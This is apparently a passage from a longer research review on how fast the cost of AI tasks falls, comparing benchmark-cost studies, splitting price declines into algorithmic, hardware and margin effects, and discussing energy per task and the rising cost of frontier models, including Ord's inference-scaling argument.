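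The 33x and 31x figures are best compared with those of most other studies, because those studies regress log price on time and release dates are exact. One could still argue for allowing some error in time, since a company could easily have released a cheap model a month earlier or later.

WeirdML's costs come from runs in the summer of 2025, so older models are listed at that summer's prices. This matters little for proprietary models, whose prices rarely change, but the companies that host open-weight models may have charged more at first. WeirdML's eleven score levels also share many models, so they are much weaker evidence than eleven independent trends. Aider Polyglot is missing many small models that could probably reach the lower scores more cheaply, which would make the measured decline in cost too slow.

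### A regression over many models

Following only the cheapest model leaves few data points per score. Gundlach and colleagues instead fit one regression to all the models tested on a benchmark. They calculate cost by multiplying token counts from Epoch AI's benchmark runs by the lowest price any provider charged. The prices come from archived copies of Artificial Analysis' website and run from April 2024 to November 2025. Each time a model's price changes, they add a data point at the new price, so 93 models provide 138 data points on GPQA Diamond. SWE-bench Verified, a test in which models fix real bugs in software projects, has only 21 points from 19 models. The third benchmark is a practice version of AIME.

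The regression is

ln(price of running the benchmark) = β₀ + β₁ × ln(s/(1 − s)) + β₂t + error

where s is the model's score as a proportion and t is time in years. At a constant score, the price falls by a factor of e^(−β₂) a year. The transformation of the score stretches the scale near its ends, so the step from 88% to 95% counts as much as the step from 50% to 73%. This is like the hedonic regression that Zhu used for token prices, but with a single benchmark in place of an estimated capability and the cost of a whole test in place of a token price.

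The main results use only models on the price-performance frontier. Gundlach and colleagues remove a model if an earlier one scored higher and cost less, since a cost-conscious buyer would have had no reason to choose it. The table gives the annual reduction factor with its 90% interval.

| Benchmark | Models on the frontier | All models |
|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x (2.4 to 11.5) | 3.8x (2.1 to 6.8) |
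| AIME (practice version) | 11.7x (5.3 to 25.9) | 7.0x (3.7 to 13.2) |
| SWE-bench Verified | 4.7x (0.7 to 32) | 1.6x (0.4 to 6.9) |

A factor below 1 means the price rose, so the results for SWE-bench Verified are consistent with no progress. They are also less exact because cached tokens make up much of the benchmark's cost, and Gundlach and colleagues had to apply current cache prices to earlier dates.

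They suggest that the rates for all models are lower because many developers care more about speed or other abilities than about the cost of these tests. The restriction may also steepen the trend by itself. An overpriced model from the first months of the data stays in the sample because it has few earlier models to compete with, while an equally overpriced model from late 2025 drops out. This makes the early part of the sample look expensive compared with the later part.

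Gundlach and colleagues also divided the models on GPQA Diamond into groups by score and estimated a separate price trend for the cheapest models in each. The price fell by a factor of 31 a year in the highest-scoring group and only 1.7 a year in the lowest. One explanation they offer is that more capable models have gained more from distillation and mixture-of-experts designs. But models also reached the highest scores most recently, so the difference may come from how new a level of performance is rather than how high it is.

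Most of these rates are far below the median decline of 50x a year in price per token that Epoch AI found in 2025. Gundlach and colleagues give three reasons: they account for the number of tokens used, they cover a later period, and they use almost ten times as many models per benchmark. Counting tokens probably explains little of the gap, because Epoch AI left out reasoning models and found that the total cost of its tests fell about as fast as price per token. Epoch AI's data also showed prices falling faster after January 2024 than before, so the later period can explain the gap only if the decline slowed during 2025. The choice of models probably matters more, because Epoch AI's series all start from record scores, whereas a regression averages over many models at both new and old levels of performance.

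### The price of thought

*The plunging price of thought* (Emberson and Roodman, 2026), a report for Epoch AI, is the broadest study of cost per task. It uses data from 2023 onward for five benchmarks: GPQA Diamond, the practice version of AIME, the first three tiers of FrontierMath (a set of very difficult mathematics problems), Chess Puzzles and Mystery Game Puzzles. For each score and date, Emberson and Roodman look for the cheapest way to reach that score with any model, reasoning setting or simulated token budget (a limit on how many tokens a model may use).

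The token budgets matter because the cost of running a reasoning model depends on how many tokens it uses. *Rising Cost of Evaluations, Falling Cost of Intelligence*, a talk on AI testing, describes how a model's score rises as it uses more tokens. Suppose a model scores 85% with 20,000 tokens per question and 75% with 5,000. A study that ran it only with 20,000 tokens would overstate the cost of reaching 75% by a factor of four. It could also credit a later, smaller model with a saving that users could already have made by lowering the original model's token limit.

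Emberson and Roodman find that the cost of reaching a given score fell by about 47% a quarter, or 13x a year. Roodman and Bye (2026) summarize the report in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*. They find that costs fell by 39% to 43% a quarter on the games (7x to 10x a year) and by 50% to 52% on mathematics (16x to 19x). The mathematics rate is somewhat above the 11.7x that Gundlach and colleagues found on AIME, but well within their interval.

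The summary also describes the trend as covering the past five years, but the measured costs begin in 2023, as Tom's Hardware's *The price of AI is crashing* points out. Roodman and Bye acknowledge that only coarser evidence extends the trend back to November 2021, when OpenAI made GPT-3 generally available.

### The 725-fold example

Roodman and Bye illustrate the trend with a score of 75% on GPQA Diamond. By their account, OpenAI's o3 reached it for $0.30 per question when it was released on January 31, 2025, and GPT-5.6 Luna reached it for $0.0004 just under 18 months later, a fall of 725x. Pplware's *Nem a eletricidade, nem as baterias*, an article on a Portuguese technology site, explains that the scale starts at the score a model would get by guessing. Guessing gives 25% because each question has four options, so a score of 75% means that 81.25% of answers are correct.

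The release date appears to be wrong. Erol and colleagues list January 31, 2025 as the release date of o3-mini, and OpenAI released the full o3 in April. The example's other details don't fit o3-mini, which got 72% of GPQA Diamond questions right in their tests, at about 1 cent per question. A higher reasoning setting might have raised the score, but at o3-mini's price of $4.40 per million output tokens, 30 cents per question would buy about 68,000 tokens. The example therefore probably describes the full o3 but gives o3-mini's release date.

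A 725-fold fall over 18 months is about 80x a year, but the same fall measured from mid-April is more than 150x a year. Both rates are far above the study's average of 13x, so this example is an unusually fast case.

### Why newly reached scores get cheaper faster

The cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls fastest just after a model first reaches it. Roodman and Bye estimate that it falls 66% a quarter at the start (75x a year) and 32% a quarter two years later (4.7x a year). If the rate slows steadily in between, the same score becomes about 37x cheaper in the first year and a further 9x cheaper in the second. Hindustan Times' *AI gets cheaper, but human thought remains priceless* notes that this slowdown is pronounced in three of the five benchmarks, so the average may not describe the other two well.

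Emberson and Roodman suggest that the first company to reach a performance level can briefly charge a premium, until competitors catch up, but they don't test this explanation. Smaller models that match the first one could produce the same pattern, and some of the early fall in price would then be a real saving in compute. List prices aren't enough to distinguish the two explanations.

The slowdown also affects the average rate of price decline. While models keep reaching new scores, the sample always contains many recently reached score levels, whose prices fall quickly. If capabilities stopped improving, no new levels would enter the sample, and the average would drift toward the slower rate of the older levels even if engineers kept improving inference at the same pace.

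### What the 13x does and doesn't include

Emberson and Roodman warn that developers may train models for popular tests, which they call "benchmark-maxxing", and that doing well on a benchmark isn't the same as doing useful work. As in the studies of token prices, the measured fall in cost is too steep if newer, cheaper models owe more of their scores to such training. Zhu flagged GPQA Diamond, among other benchmarks, for possible contamination. But costs also fell quickly for FrontierMath and the games, so problems with one test probably didn't produce the whole trend.

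The 13x figure also assumes that the user always moves to the cheapest adequate model. A user who always switches six months late sees the same rate of decline, but at any date pays about 3.6 times the best available price. Someone who keeps using one proprietary model may save nothing, since its list price usually stays the same.

One reader of Roodman and Bye's summary objects that finished work also requires retries, software to check the results, and a person to approve them, and these costs may not fall as fast. Suppose a task needs $1 of computation and $5 of human review. If computation becomes 13x cheaper, the total falls from $6 to $5.08, or by 15%. The measured rate can still be correct, since it covers only the model's share of the cost, but the price of automated work may fall more slowly.

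Roodman and Bye also compare AI with other technologies. They say that AI's price falls four times as fast as that of DNA sequencing, which fell 1.84x a year. This compares the logarithms of the annual factors, which are 2.56 for AI's 13x and 0.61 for 1.84x. Pplware gives the other annual factors as 1.51x for computing from 1940 to 2001, 1.16x for lithium-ion batteries and 1.05x for American household electricity. Those are market prices of fairly uniform products, while the figure for AI follows whichever product is cheapest at a particular task, which favours AI.

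Emberson and Roodman don't present 13x as exact, because they have three years of data and several reasonable ways to average it. They are confident, however, that costs fell very quickly.

### Zhu's per-task series

Zhu tried to provide an independent estimate by multiplying each model's posted price by the number of output tokens it needed to complete a fixed set of tests. The revised paper withdraws the first version's result and concludes that the data don't establish a fall in the quality-adjusted price of a task.

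Zhu's three versions of the index show different directions of change, and all three intervals include zero. A regression over the whole period from April 2025 to July 2026 gives a rise of 0.31 log points a year (95% interval −0.61 to 1.45). Using 7-month windows gives a rise of 0.79, and using 13-month windows, which produce results only from March 2026, gives a fall of 0.48.

The main weakness is that the token counts come from a single measurement in the summer of 2026. About two thirds of the observations therefore combine an old price with a later token count. If a provider updated a model to reason more briefly, the index would not show the saving.

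Zhu explains that the data can't test Emberson and Roodman's finding, even though none of Zhu's intervals includes a fall of 13x a year (2.56 log points). Of the 87 models that set the lowest cost in Emberson and Roodman's data between April 2025 and July 2026, Zhu has per-task prices for only 14. If each model is counted once for every month it held the lowest cost, the overlap is 54 out of 578. An index without most of the cheapest models can't show how fast the lowest cost fell. Zhu's index also averages over the market, so it would probably fall more slowly than the lowest cost even with perfect token counts.

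### Comparing the rates

The table lists the main studies, along with studies of price per token for comparison. Ranges reflect different benchmarks, score levels or methods, not statistical uncertainty.

| Study or data | Unit | Period | What is held constant | Fall per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2025 | Price per token | Varies, to early 2025 | Score, cheapest model | 9x to 900x, median 50x |
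| Zhu, matched models | Price per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | The model itself | 1.07x |
| Zhu, hedonic index | Price per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | Estimated capability, market average | 1.4x to 2.4x |
| Zhu, cheapest models | Price per token | January 2025 to July 2026 | Minimum capability | 1.6x to 2.3x |
| Erol and colleagues | Cost per correct answer, including human experts | May 2024 to early 2025 | The set of problems | 3.2x (AIME), 24.5x (MATH-500) |
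| WeirdML | Cost per task | Mid-2023 to mid-2025 | Score, cheapest model | 33x to 146x |
| Aider Polyglot | Cost per task | About a year to mid-2025 | Score, cheapest model | 31x to 3,200x |
| Gundlach and colleagues, frontier | Cost of running a benchmark | April 2024 to November 2025 | Score, by regression | 4.7x to 11.7x |
| Gundlach and colleagues, all models | Cost of running a benchmark | April 2024 to November 2025 | Score, by regression | 1.6x to 7.0x |
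| Emberson and Roodman | Cost per question | 2023 to 2026 | Score, cheapest route | 13x |
| Zhu, per task | Cost of a fixed set of tests | April 2025 to July 2026 | Estimated capability, market average | Not established |

Much of the spread comes from how recently models first reached a given level of performance. In Emberson and Roodman's data alone, the price falls 75x a year for a new level and 4.7x a year for one that is two years old, a wider gap than the one between most of the studies. This difference helps explain the 900x in Epoch AI's earlier work, which came from a seven-month series that began with a record score. It also fits the 31x and 1.7x in Gundlach and colleagues' highest and lowest groups.

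The measured price decline also depends on whether a study tracks the cheapest model or the average one. Newly released models often cost about as much per token as the ones they replace, so the average price adjusts slowly, while a single cheap release can lower the minimum severalfold in a day. Forecasting when an ability will become cheap enough for a given use requires the minimum price, while estimating how much customers save requires something closer to an average weighted by what they buy.

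Measuring cost per task instead of price per token can lower or raise the estimated rate of improvement, depending on the period. It lowers the rate when newer models generate more tokens to reach the same score, as the first reasoning models did, and raises it when newer models need less reasoning to reach that score. Both happened between early 2023 and 2026.

The largest remaining conflict is between Emberson and Roodman's 13x and the 1.6x to 2.3x that Zhu found for the cheapest models above a minimum capability. Both studies track the lowest price, and Zhu's period lies within theirs. Much of the difference is probably due to the age of the capability levels, because several models already exceeded Zhu's minimum levels in January 2025. For two-year-old levels, Emberson and Roodman's rate is 4.7x, about twice Zhu's upper figure. The two results would agree if the number of tokens needed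 to reach those levels also fell by about half each year. Testing that would require monthly token counts, which nobody has published for most models.

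## Cost and energy data: how much of the price fall is efficiency

The price of a task can fall because the task takes less computation, because computation gets cheaper, or because the seller accepts a smaller profit or a loss. If a task becomes 12x cheaper in a year while chips deliver 1.5x more computation per dollar and the ratio of price to cost halves, better models and software account for the remaining 4x. Only that 4x lets a company get more work out of the chips it already has.

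### Separating algorithms, hardware and margins

Most sellers publish their prices but not their costs, so Gundlach and colleagues use open-weight models to estimate how much of the price fall comes from efficiency. Any company can host these models, so a host that charges far more than its costs should lose customers to a cheaper one. The researchers therefore assume that the lowest price for an open-weight model is close to the cost of serving it, and they repeat their regression of benchmark cost on score and date on only these models.

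Among open-weight models on the price-performance frontier, the cost of reaching a fixed score fell by 4.6x a year on GPQA Diamond and 4.7x on the practice version of AIME. Dividing by the gain from cheaper hardware leaves 3.2x a year (90% interval 1.5 to 6.8) for GPQA Diamond and 3.3x (1.4 to 7.9) for AIME. Gundlach and colleagues round this to 3x a year and attribute it to algorithms, broadly defined to include serving software. The intervals leave out uncertainty in the hardware gain, so the real uncertainty is larger.

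They estimate the effect of shrinking margins by dividing the rate for closed models by the rate for open ones. Their published rates are for open models and for all models together, and with those the split is:

| Benchmark | Total fall per year | Algorithms | Hardware | Remainder (margins) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | 5.3x | 3.2x | 1.43x | 1.15x |
| AIME (practice version) | 11.7x | 3.3x | 1.43x | 2.5x |

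The last column probably reflects more than falling margins. A provider charges the same price per token for chemistry questions as for algebra, so a cut in its markup makes both tests cheaper by the same factor. Competition alone can't easily explain 1.15x on one test and 2.5x on the other. Closed models may have improved faster than open ones at mathematics, or started using fewer tokens on it, and either would be a real gain in efficiency. The difference could also be noise, since the intervals are wide.

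### Which open-weight models count

The 3x estimate depends heavily on restricting the sample to frontier models. For all open-weight models, the hardware-adjusted rate on GPQA Diamond is 0.85x a year (0.43 to 1.70), which means no measurable gain. On AIME it is 1.9x (0.96 to 3.6), but that interval also barely includes 1x, or no gain.

The frontier is the right sample for measuring the cost of a fixed capability, but restricting the data to it can by itself make the trend steeper. The 3.2x figure would be easier to trust if the typical open-weight model had also become cheaper on GPQA Diamond, even if more slowly.

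The frontier samples are also small, with 35 prices on GPQA Diamond and 30 on AIME, and one model can supply several of them. Gundlach and colleagues exclude price increases, which they usually trace to a cheap host dropping an old model. This mainly affects the sample of all models, because a model whose price rose would drop off the frontier anyway. Including the increases would probably make the average trend even flatter.

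### How much cheaper computation has become

The hardware adjustment appears to contain a small error. Gundlach and colleagues cite a 2024 Epoch AI analysis as finding that the cost of fixed performance fell by 30% a year. That is a factor of 1.43, and their adjusted and unadjusted rates differ by exactly that factor. But the analysis is titled *Performance per dollar improves around 30% each year*, which is a factor of 1.3. Using 1.3 raises the algorithmic part to 3.5x on GPQA Diamond and 3.6x on AIME.

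More recent data bring the estimate back down. The 2024 analysis compared leading chips at their release prices, including a share of the server. Epoch AI has since found that performance per dollar across all AI chips sold in each quarter grew by 49% a year from 2023 to 2025 (90% interval 36% to 66%). Dividing by 1.49 gives an estimate of 3.1x on both benchmarks.

That growth was uneven, with performance per dollar rising by only 6% a year until mid-2024, then roughly doubling each year as buyers moved to NVIDIA's Blackwell chips. Gundlach and colleagues' prices run from April 2024 to November 2025, which covers most of the fast period. Epoch AI's quarterly figures imply a gain of 2.4x between the second quarter of 2024 and the last quarter of 2025, or 1.8x a year. Dividing the annual price fall by 1.8x leaves only 2.6x a year for algorithmic progress.

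Providers also keep using their older chips. Averaged over all chips sold since the start of 2023, performance per dollar rose by about 1.45x a year over the same six quarters, almost the same as the 1.43x that Gundlach and colleagues used. Whether 1.45x or 1.8x is the better divisor depends on how scarce chips are. When new chips are easy to get, owners of old ones must lower their rental prices until both cost the same per operation, so prices follow the performance per dollar of new chips. When chips are scarce, old ones hold their value and customers benefit from the new chips' gains later.

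Evidence on GPU rental prices is patchy. *Are frontier labs making 80+% gross margins on LLM inference?*, a blog post by Lee from early 2025, put an H100 at about $1.75 to $2.50 an hour on a long contract. Supply was tight in 2026, and Epoch AI expected a shortage of compute to raise the price of access to the most capable models. According to Sacra, a research firm that covers private companies, Anthropic's ratio of revenue to compute spending fell from 2.08 in the second quarter of 2026 to 1.72 in the third, and Anthropic attributed the drop mainly to $5 billion of more expensive short-term compute. For a company that has to buy capacity at short notice, the cost per operation may have risen in 2026 even though new chips offer more performance per dollar. Any fall in its prices would then have to come from better algorithms or lower margins.

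All these hardware figures use chips' rated operations per second, which leave out memory and the links between chips. Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, a page of summaries, reports that capacity for agentic inference (running models that work through long, many-step tasks) grew 4.6x in a year while computing capacity grew 2.6x. Per rated operation, the world's chips became about 1.8x better at such work. If the same correction applied to Gundlach and colleagues' data, the algorithmic part would fall to about 1.8x a year. The correction probably applies only in part, because agents process much longer texts than GPQA Diamond's questions and so depend more on memory.

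Collecting all the prices on one date avoids the hardware adjustment, because every host then has access to the same chips. Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues did this in an earlier version of their work, mostly with prices from May 2025. A regression on open-weight models gave a fall of 3x to 4x a year in price per token. Following the cheapest open-weight model in each band of scores gave 7x to 28x, with a geometric mean of 11.8x. But a host with few customers for an old model can't fill its batches and may charge more per token, which can make old models look less efficient than they were.

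### Whether open-weight prices follow cost

DeepSeek's own figures show that the price of an open-weight model can be far above the cost of running it. In early 2025 the company published one day's costs for its V3 and R1 models. It used an average of 1,814 H800 chips, a version of the H100 for the Chinese market. At an assumed rent of $2 an hour each, they cost $87,072 for the day. According to Analytics Vidhya's *DeepSeek #OpenSourceWeek Day 6*, DeepSeek would have earned $562,027, or 6.5 times the cost, if it had billed every token at R1's list price, which was $2.19 per million tokens for output.

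The News International's *DeepSeek boasts 545% daily profitability potential* reports the company's warning that its actual revenue was substantially lower, because V3 was priced below R1, the website and app were free, and prices dropped at night. The 6.5x is therefore a poor guide to DeepSeek's profits, but a better one to the markup in R1's list price, since R1 is a further-trained version of V3 and costs about the same per token to run. That markup is over chip rental alone, and DeepSeek also has to pay for staff and research from it.

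An outside test supports a large gap between cost and price. LMSYS's *Deploying DeepSeek with PD Disaggregation and Large-Scale Expert Parallelism* (2025) describes a copy of DeepSeek's serving system, built with public software and run on 96 H100 chips. Each eight-chip server generated 22,300 output tokens a second, and LMSYS put the cost at $0.20 per million output tokens, about a fifth of DeepSeek's own price for its chat model. At that speed, the cost works out to $16 an hour per server, or $2 an hour per chip, the same rent that DeepSeek assumed. The estimate also assumes that the chips are always busy, and a host that kept them busy half the time would pay $0.40 per million.

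Gundlach and colleagues reduce this problem by using the lowest price from any host. In the earlier version, they note that developers of open-weight models often charge much more than other hosts. When a reader questioned whether even the lowest price matches marginal cost, they agreed that many hosts still set prices for fast responses, but hoped that always choosing the cheapest host would at least select companies that make similar choices.

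Markups bias the estimate only if they change over time. If hosts always charged three times their costs, prices and costs would fall at the same rate. But if the cheapest host's markup fell from 6x to 1.5x over the 19 months of price data, that alone would lower prices by 2.4x a year, and the algorithmic part would shrink from 3.2x to 1.3x.

A fall of that size is possible but unproven. DeepSeek's list price was several times its cost in early 2025, while Epoch AI guessed that Moonshot was selling Kimi K2.6 close to cost in 2026. If those two cases were typical, competition lowered prices for open-weight models as well as closed ones. But the two cases involve different companies, and neither price was necessarily the lowest available.

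### Margins at the large laboratories

Only a closed model's developer and its partners can sell it, so its price can differ from its cost for longer. The best public evidence on these margins comes from Anthropic's 2026 filing for a stock-market listing. Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* gives these figures:

| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
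|---|---|---|
| Revenue | $1.16 billion | $16.29 billion |
| Cost of serving customers | $1.02 billion | $2.38 billion |
| Revenue per dollar of serving cost | $1.14 | $6.84 |
| Share of revenue left after serving costs | 12% | 85% |

Anthropic's markup over serving cost rose sixfold in a year, so shrinking margins can't explain any fall in its average price. If its average price per token stayed the same, the company served 14 times as many tokens at 2.3 times the total cost, so its cost per token fell by a factor of six. If the average price halved, the cost per token fell by a factor of 12. Either decline includes the effects of cheaper chips and fuller use of them, as well as better algorithms.

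The calculation has several weak points. Anthropic runs all its work on one pool of compute and doesn't disclose how it splits the cost between serving, research and training. It also buys capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, so in early 2025 it may have been paying for chips it didn't yet need. The serving costs may exclude free use of Claude. Adding Tom's Hardware's upper estimates for free use ($119 million and $640 million) changes the markups to 1.02x and 5.4x, which is still a fivefold rise. Payments to cloud resellers and other partners, plus marketing, reduce the 85% to 66%.

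Outside estimates of margins can be far off. Before Anthropic published its figures, PitchBook (2026) used compute data to estimate the company's gross margin at about 44% for the second quarter, which implies prices 1.8 times cost. The filing's figure for the half-year is 6.8 times cost. Epoch AI's guess that OpenAI earns a 50% margin is no better founded, so cost comparisons that depend on it are very uncertain.

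OpenAI's price cuts on recently released models give a rough test of how far a price can move without a new model. On July 30, 2026, three weeks after GPT-5.6 came out, OpenAI cut the price of the smallest version, Luna, by 80%, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens. It cut the price of the mid-range version, Terra, by 20% and left the price of the largest, Sol, unchanged.

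OpenAI's *Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6* (2026) attributes the cuts to efficiency. It says Sol rewrote some of the kernels, which helped lower the cost of serving "the model" by 20%, and ran experiments that made token generation more than 15% more efficient. Willison (2026), a programmer who writes about language models, quotes a companion post in which OpenAI describes how Sol found work that the software could precompute, skip or run in parallel. If the two gains are separate and apply to every version, their combined efficiency gain is about 1.4x.

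Terra's price cut equals the 20% saving in serving cost, but Luna's price fell 5x, which leaves a factor of about 3.5 unexplained. Unless other savings account for it, OpenAI either charged at least 3.5 times its cost for Luna at launch or now sells it at a loss. OpenAI may have made other savings specific to Luna that it didn't quantify. Axios' *OpenAI cuts GPT-5.6 prices* (2026) points to commercial pressure from cheaper Chinese open-weight models, which had pushed OpenAI and Anthropic to justify their prices.

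This cut probably affects Roodman and Bye's 725-fold example, which ends with Luna at $0.0004 per GPQA Diamond question at about the date of the cut. At the reduced price, $0.0004 buys at most 330 output tokens. At the launch price it would buy fewer than 70, very few for a difficult science question. If the example uses the reduced price, a single pricing decision accounts for a factor of 5, and the fall at launch prices was 145-fold.

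Margins have therefore moved in both directions. Luna's price fell much faster than the published cost savings would explain, while Anthropic's costs fell much faster than its prices. Estimates of efficiency gains based on closed models' prices can be too high for one company and too low for another in the same year.

### Energy per task

Unlike prices, energy measurements aren't affected by sellers' markups, but they still reflect hardware gains. Rahman, in *Leading ML hardware becomes 40% more energy-efficient each year*, finds that the energy efficiency of leading chips has doubled about every two years.

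Gundlach and colleagues support their estimate of 3x a year with *Intelligence per Watt* (Saad-Falcon et al., 2025). *Intelligence per Watt* divides the accuracy of models small enough to run on a personal computer by the power they use. With hardware held constant, better models raised this ratio by 3.1x from 2023 to 2025, which is only about 1.8x a year. Gundlach and colleagues seem to treat the 3.1x as an annual rate in one passage, where they compare it with their own, but their conclusion describes the energy estimates as close to 1.7x a year.

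The ratio also doesn't measure the energy needed to reach a fixed score, so the 1.8x could understate how fast that energy fell. If a new model uses the same power as an old one and raises accuracy from 40% to 80%, accuracy per watt only doubles. But reaching 80% with the old generation might have taken a model ten times larger, or been impossible. The 1.8x also comes from small local models, which run without the large batches that make data centres efficient.

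Google has reported a much larger gain. *Measuring the environmental impact of delivering AI at Google Scale* (2025) put the energy for the median text prompt in Google's Gemini apps at 0.24 watt-hours, 33 times less than a year earlier. The figure includes energy used by idle machines and cooling as well as the AI chips. Much of the outside criticism was about how Google counted water and carbon emissions, which doesn't affect the trend in energy.

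Google's 33x energy reduction is for the median prompt, and Google didn't hold the task or the quality of the answer constant. If it moved most users to a smaller model, the median would drop at once, even if the energy needed for any given answer hadn't changed. The median also doesn't reflect how much energy the longest requests take. If 60% of prompts use 0.2 watt-hours and the rest, which need long reasoning, use 5, the median is 0.2 but the average is 2.1. The 33x reduction shows that a large provider could greatly reduce the energy for a typical request within a year, but it can't be compared directly with a rate measured at a fixed benchmark score.

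Energy is also a small part of the cost. An H100 draws up to about 700 watts, so at 10 cents per kilowatt-hour its electricity costs about 7 cents an hour, compared with roughly $2 to rent the chip. Even a large fall in energy per task would barely lower the price unless the task also took less time on the chip. In practice, energy and chip time often fall together, so energy is still a useful check on the amount of computation.

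### How much is left for algorithms

The table shows how the algorithmic part changes when the assumptions in Gundlach and colleagues' estimate are changed one at a time. The last two rows are hypothetical and spread the change in markup over the 19 months of price data.

| Assumption | GPQA Diamond | AIME |
|---|---|---|
| Published estimate | 3.2x | 3.3x |
| Hardware gain of 1.3x a year | 3.5x | 3.6x |
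| Hardware gain of 1.8x a year | 2.6x | 2.6x |
| All open-weight models | 0.85x | 1.9x |
| Open-weight markups halved | 2.1x | 2.1x |
| Open-weight markups doubled | 5.0x | 5.1x |

A defensible range for the algorithmic part of the price fall is about 2x to 4x a year, for a buyer who always uses the cheapest adequate model. This range allows for plausible hardware adjustments and a moderate fall in markups. The energy result, 1.8x, is just below it. The statistical intervals alone are wider, from about 1.4x to 7.9x. The range doesn't apply to the typical open-weight model, which may have gained much less.

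Correcting the error in the hardware factor changes the result by only 10%. The least certain part of the estimate is the assumption that the markup on the cheapest open-weight models stayed the same. DeepSeek's disclosure covers a single day, so it shows the size of one company's markup but not whether it rose or fell. Comparable figures from the same host a year or two apart, including its hourly chip costs and the tokens it served, would allow the change in markup to be measured instead of assumed to be zero.

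## Frontier spending: why the best results keep costing more

While the price of reaching a fixed benchmark score fell several-fold a year, the price of running whichever model scored best went up. Gundlach and colleagues estimate that it rose 3x to 18x a year across GPQA Diamond, SWE-bench Verified and the practice version of AIME, and attribute the rise to larger models and longer reasoning. In one extreme case, OpenAI spent about $3,000 per task to run a high-effort version of o3 on ARC-AGI, a set of visual puzzles.

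The range is wide partly because few models set records during the study. Seven did on GPQA Diamond and five on each of the other benchmarks, so each growth rate comes from a line through five or seven points. It is clearer that costs are rising than how fast they are rising.

### Progress at a constant price

Higher spending may explain part of the rise in benchmark scores. To find out how much, Gundlach and colleagues fit two regressions:

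ln(s/(1 − s)) = α + βt + error

ln(s/(1 − s)) = α + γt + δ × log(price) + error

Here s is a model's score as a proportion, t is time in years and price is the cost of running the benchmark. β is the observed improvement per year, while γ is the improvement per year among models that cost the same to run. If γ is much smaller than β, much of the progress coincided with higher spending.

| Benchmark | Models included | Data points | Trend per year (β) | Trend at constant price (γ) |
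|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPQA Diamond | Price-performance frontier | 53 | 1.30 | 0.68 |
| GPQA Diamond | Record-setting | 7 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Price-performance frontier | 13 | 1.10 | 0.89 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Record-setting | 5 | 1.00 | 0.77 |
| AIME (practice version) | Price-performance frontier | 42 | 2.60 | 2.20 |
| AIME (practice version) | Record-setting | 5 | 2.50 | 3.30 |

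For models on the price-performance frontier, holding price constant roughly halves the trend on GPQA Diamond. The trend falls from 1.30, which would take a score from 50% to 79% in a year, to 0.68, which would take it to 66%. The effect is much smaller on the other two benchmarks. Gundlach and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning, which doesn't directly make a model more expensive to run, improved coding and mathematics more.

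The coefficients suggest another reason. In a regression like this, the gap between β and γ equals δ times the yearly rise in the logarithm of price. If δ is the gain from a tenfold higher price, which fits the study's other results, the cost of running frontier models rose about 12x a year on GPQA Diamond but only about 1.9x on AIME and SWE-bench Verified. Prices rose less on AIME even though spending more was at least as useful there, since a tenfold higher price went with a gain of 1.5 on AIME and 0.57 on GPQA Diamond.

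Among the record-setting models, however, controlling for price doesn't change the estimated rate of progress on GPQA Diamond, and it makes progress on AIME look faster, which would mean that more expensive models did worse. Two or four spare data points are too few to support a conclusion either way. The claim that half of the progress on GPQA Diamond came with higher spending therefore depends on the larger group of models that offered good value at some price.

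The trend at constant price also isn't a measure of better algorithms alone, because a dollar buys more computation each year.

### Ord's argument that the cost will last

The philosopher Toby Ord argues that the rising cost is a lasting feature of how developers now improve models. In *Evidence that Recent AI Gains are Mostly from Inference-Scaling* (October 2025), he compared Claude 3.7 Sonnet, an early reasoning model, with the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which he assumed was its starting point. He plotted the reasoning model's score against the logarithm of the number of tokens it wrote and drew a line through the points. The older model scored slightly below the line. That vertical gap is the gain from reinforcement learning at the same answer length, and the rest of the improvement came from longer answers.

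| Benchmark | Gain at the same length | Gain from longer answers | Share from longer answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, hardest level | 6 points | 28 points | 82% |
| GPQA Diamond | 9 points | 15 points | 63% |
| AIME (practice version) | 4 points | 45 points | 92% |

The longest answers on the MATH questions were about 30 times as long as the older model's. An earlier Epoch AI analysis had attributed about half the gain to reinforcement learning, because the reasoning model did much better than its predecessor even with its reasoning switched off. But it still wrote about twice as much as the older model in that mode, so part of that improvement also came from length.

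The percentages show how the gain is paid for better than they show what caused it. The older model couldn't have made good use of 30 times as many tokens without the extra training, so the gain required both. Ord points out that a developer pays for the training once but pays for the tokens with every answer. One pair of models from one company is also limited evidence for a claim about recent AI progress in general.

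Ord's *How Well Does RL Scale?* examines whether more reinforcement learning could replace the extra tokens. It uses two charts that OpenAI published when it announced o1 in September 2024. One plots the model's AIME score against the compute used for reinforcement learning, and the other plots it against the compute used to answer. Ord reads both horizontal axes as covering about a hundredfold range. Over that range, more inference raised the score from about 20% to 80%, while more reinforcement learning raised it from about 33% to 66%. The second slope is roughly half the first, so matching the gain from 10x more inference compute takes about 100x more reinforcement learning compute, and going from 20% to 80% by training alone would take 10,000x.

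The 10,000x figure is a round number. At 33 points per hundredfold increase, a gain of 60 points takes about 4,000x. A later OpenAI chart shows the score rising from about 26% to 88% over four orders of magnitude of training for o1 and o3, which would put the figure at about 7,000x. The argument holds with either 4,000x or 7,000x.

Ord finds the same pattern when he compares models. OpenAI used about ten times as much reinforcement learning to train o3 as it did for o1, and o3 needed about a third as many tokens to reach the same score. GPT-5 needed about a third as many as o3 on a version of SWE-bench and on GPQA Diamond. That would fit another tenfold increase in reinforcement learning, though OpenAI hasn't disclosed one. The newer models probably had other improvements too, in which case reinforcement learning accounts for less of the reduction in tokens than Ord suggests.

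Developers could accept this exchange rate while reinforcement learning was a tiny part of training. If it starts at 1% of pre-training compute, a tenfold increase raises total training compute by only 9%, which is well worth it to cut the tokens per answer to a third. Once reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pre-training, the next tenfold increase multiplies total training compute by 5.5. A chart from xAI suggested that Grok 4 had reached this point by July 2025. Ord concludes that the gains from reinforcement learning that need little extra compute are almost over, which leaves longer answers as the main way to turn more compute into better results.

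He is less certain about the overall effect. In *The Scaling Series Discussion Thread* (Tremlett and Ord, 2026), he expects scaling's contribution to AI progress to fall by perhaps half, with noticeable slowing from 2027 onward, but he says developers may find a new kind of scaling.

### Denain's reply

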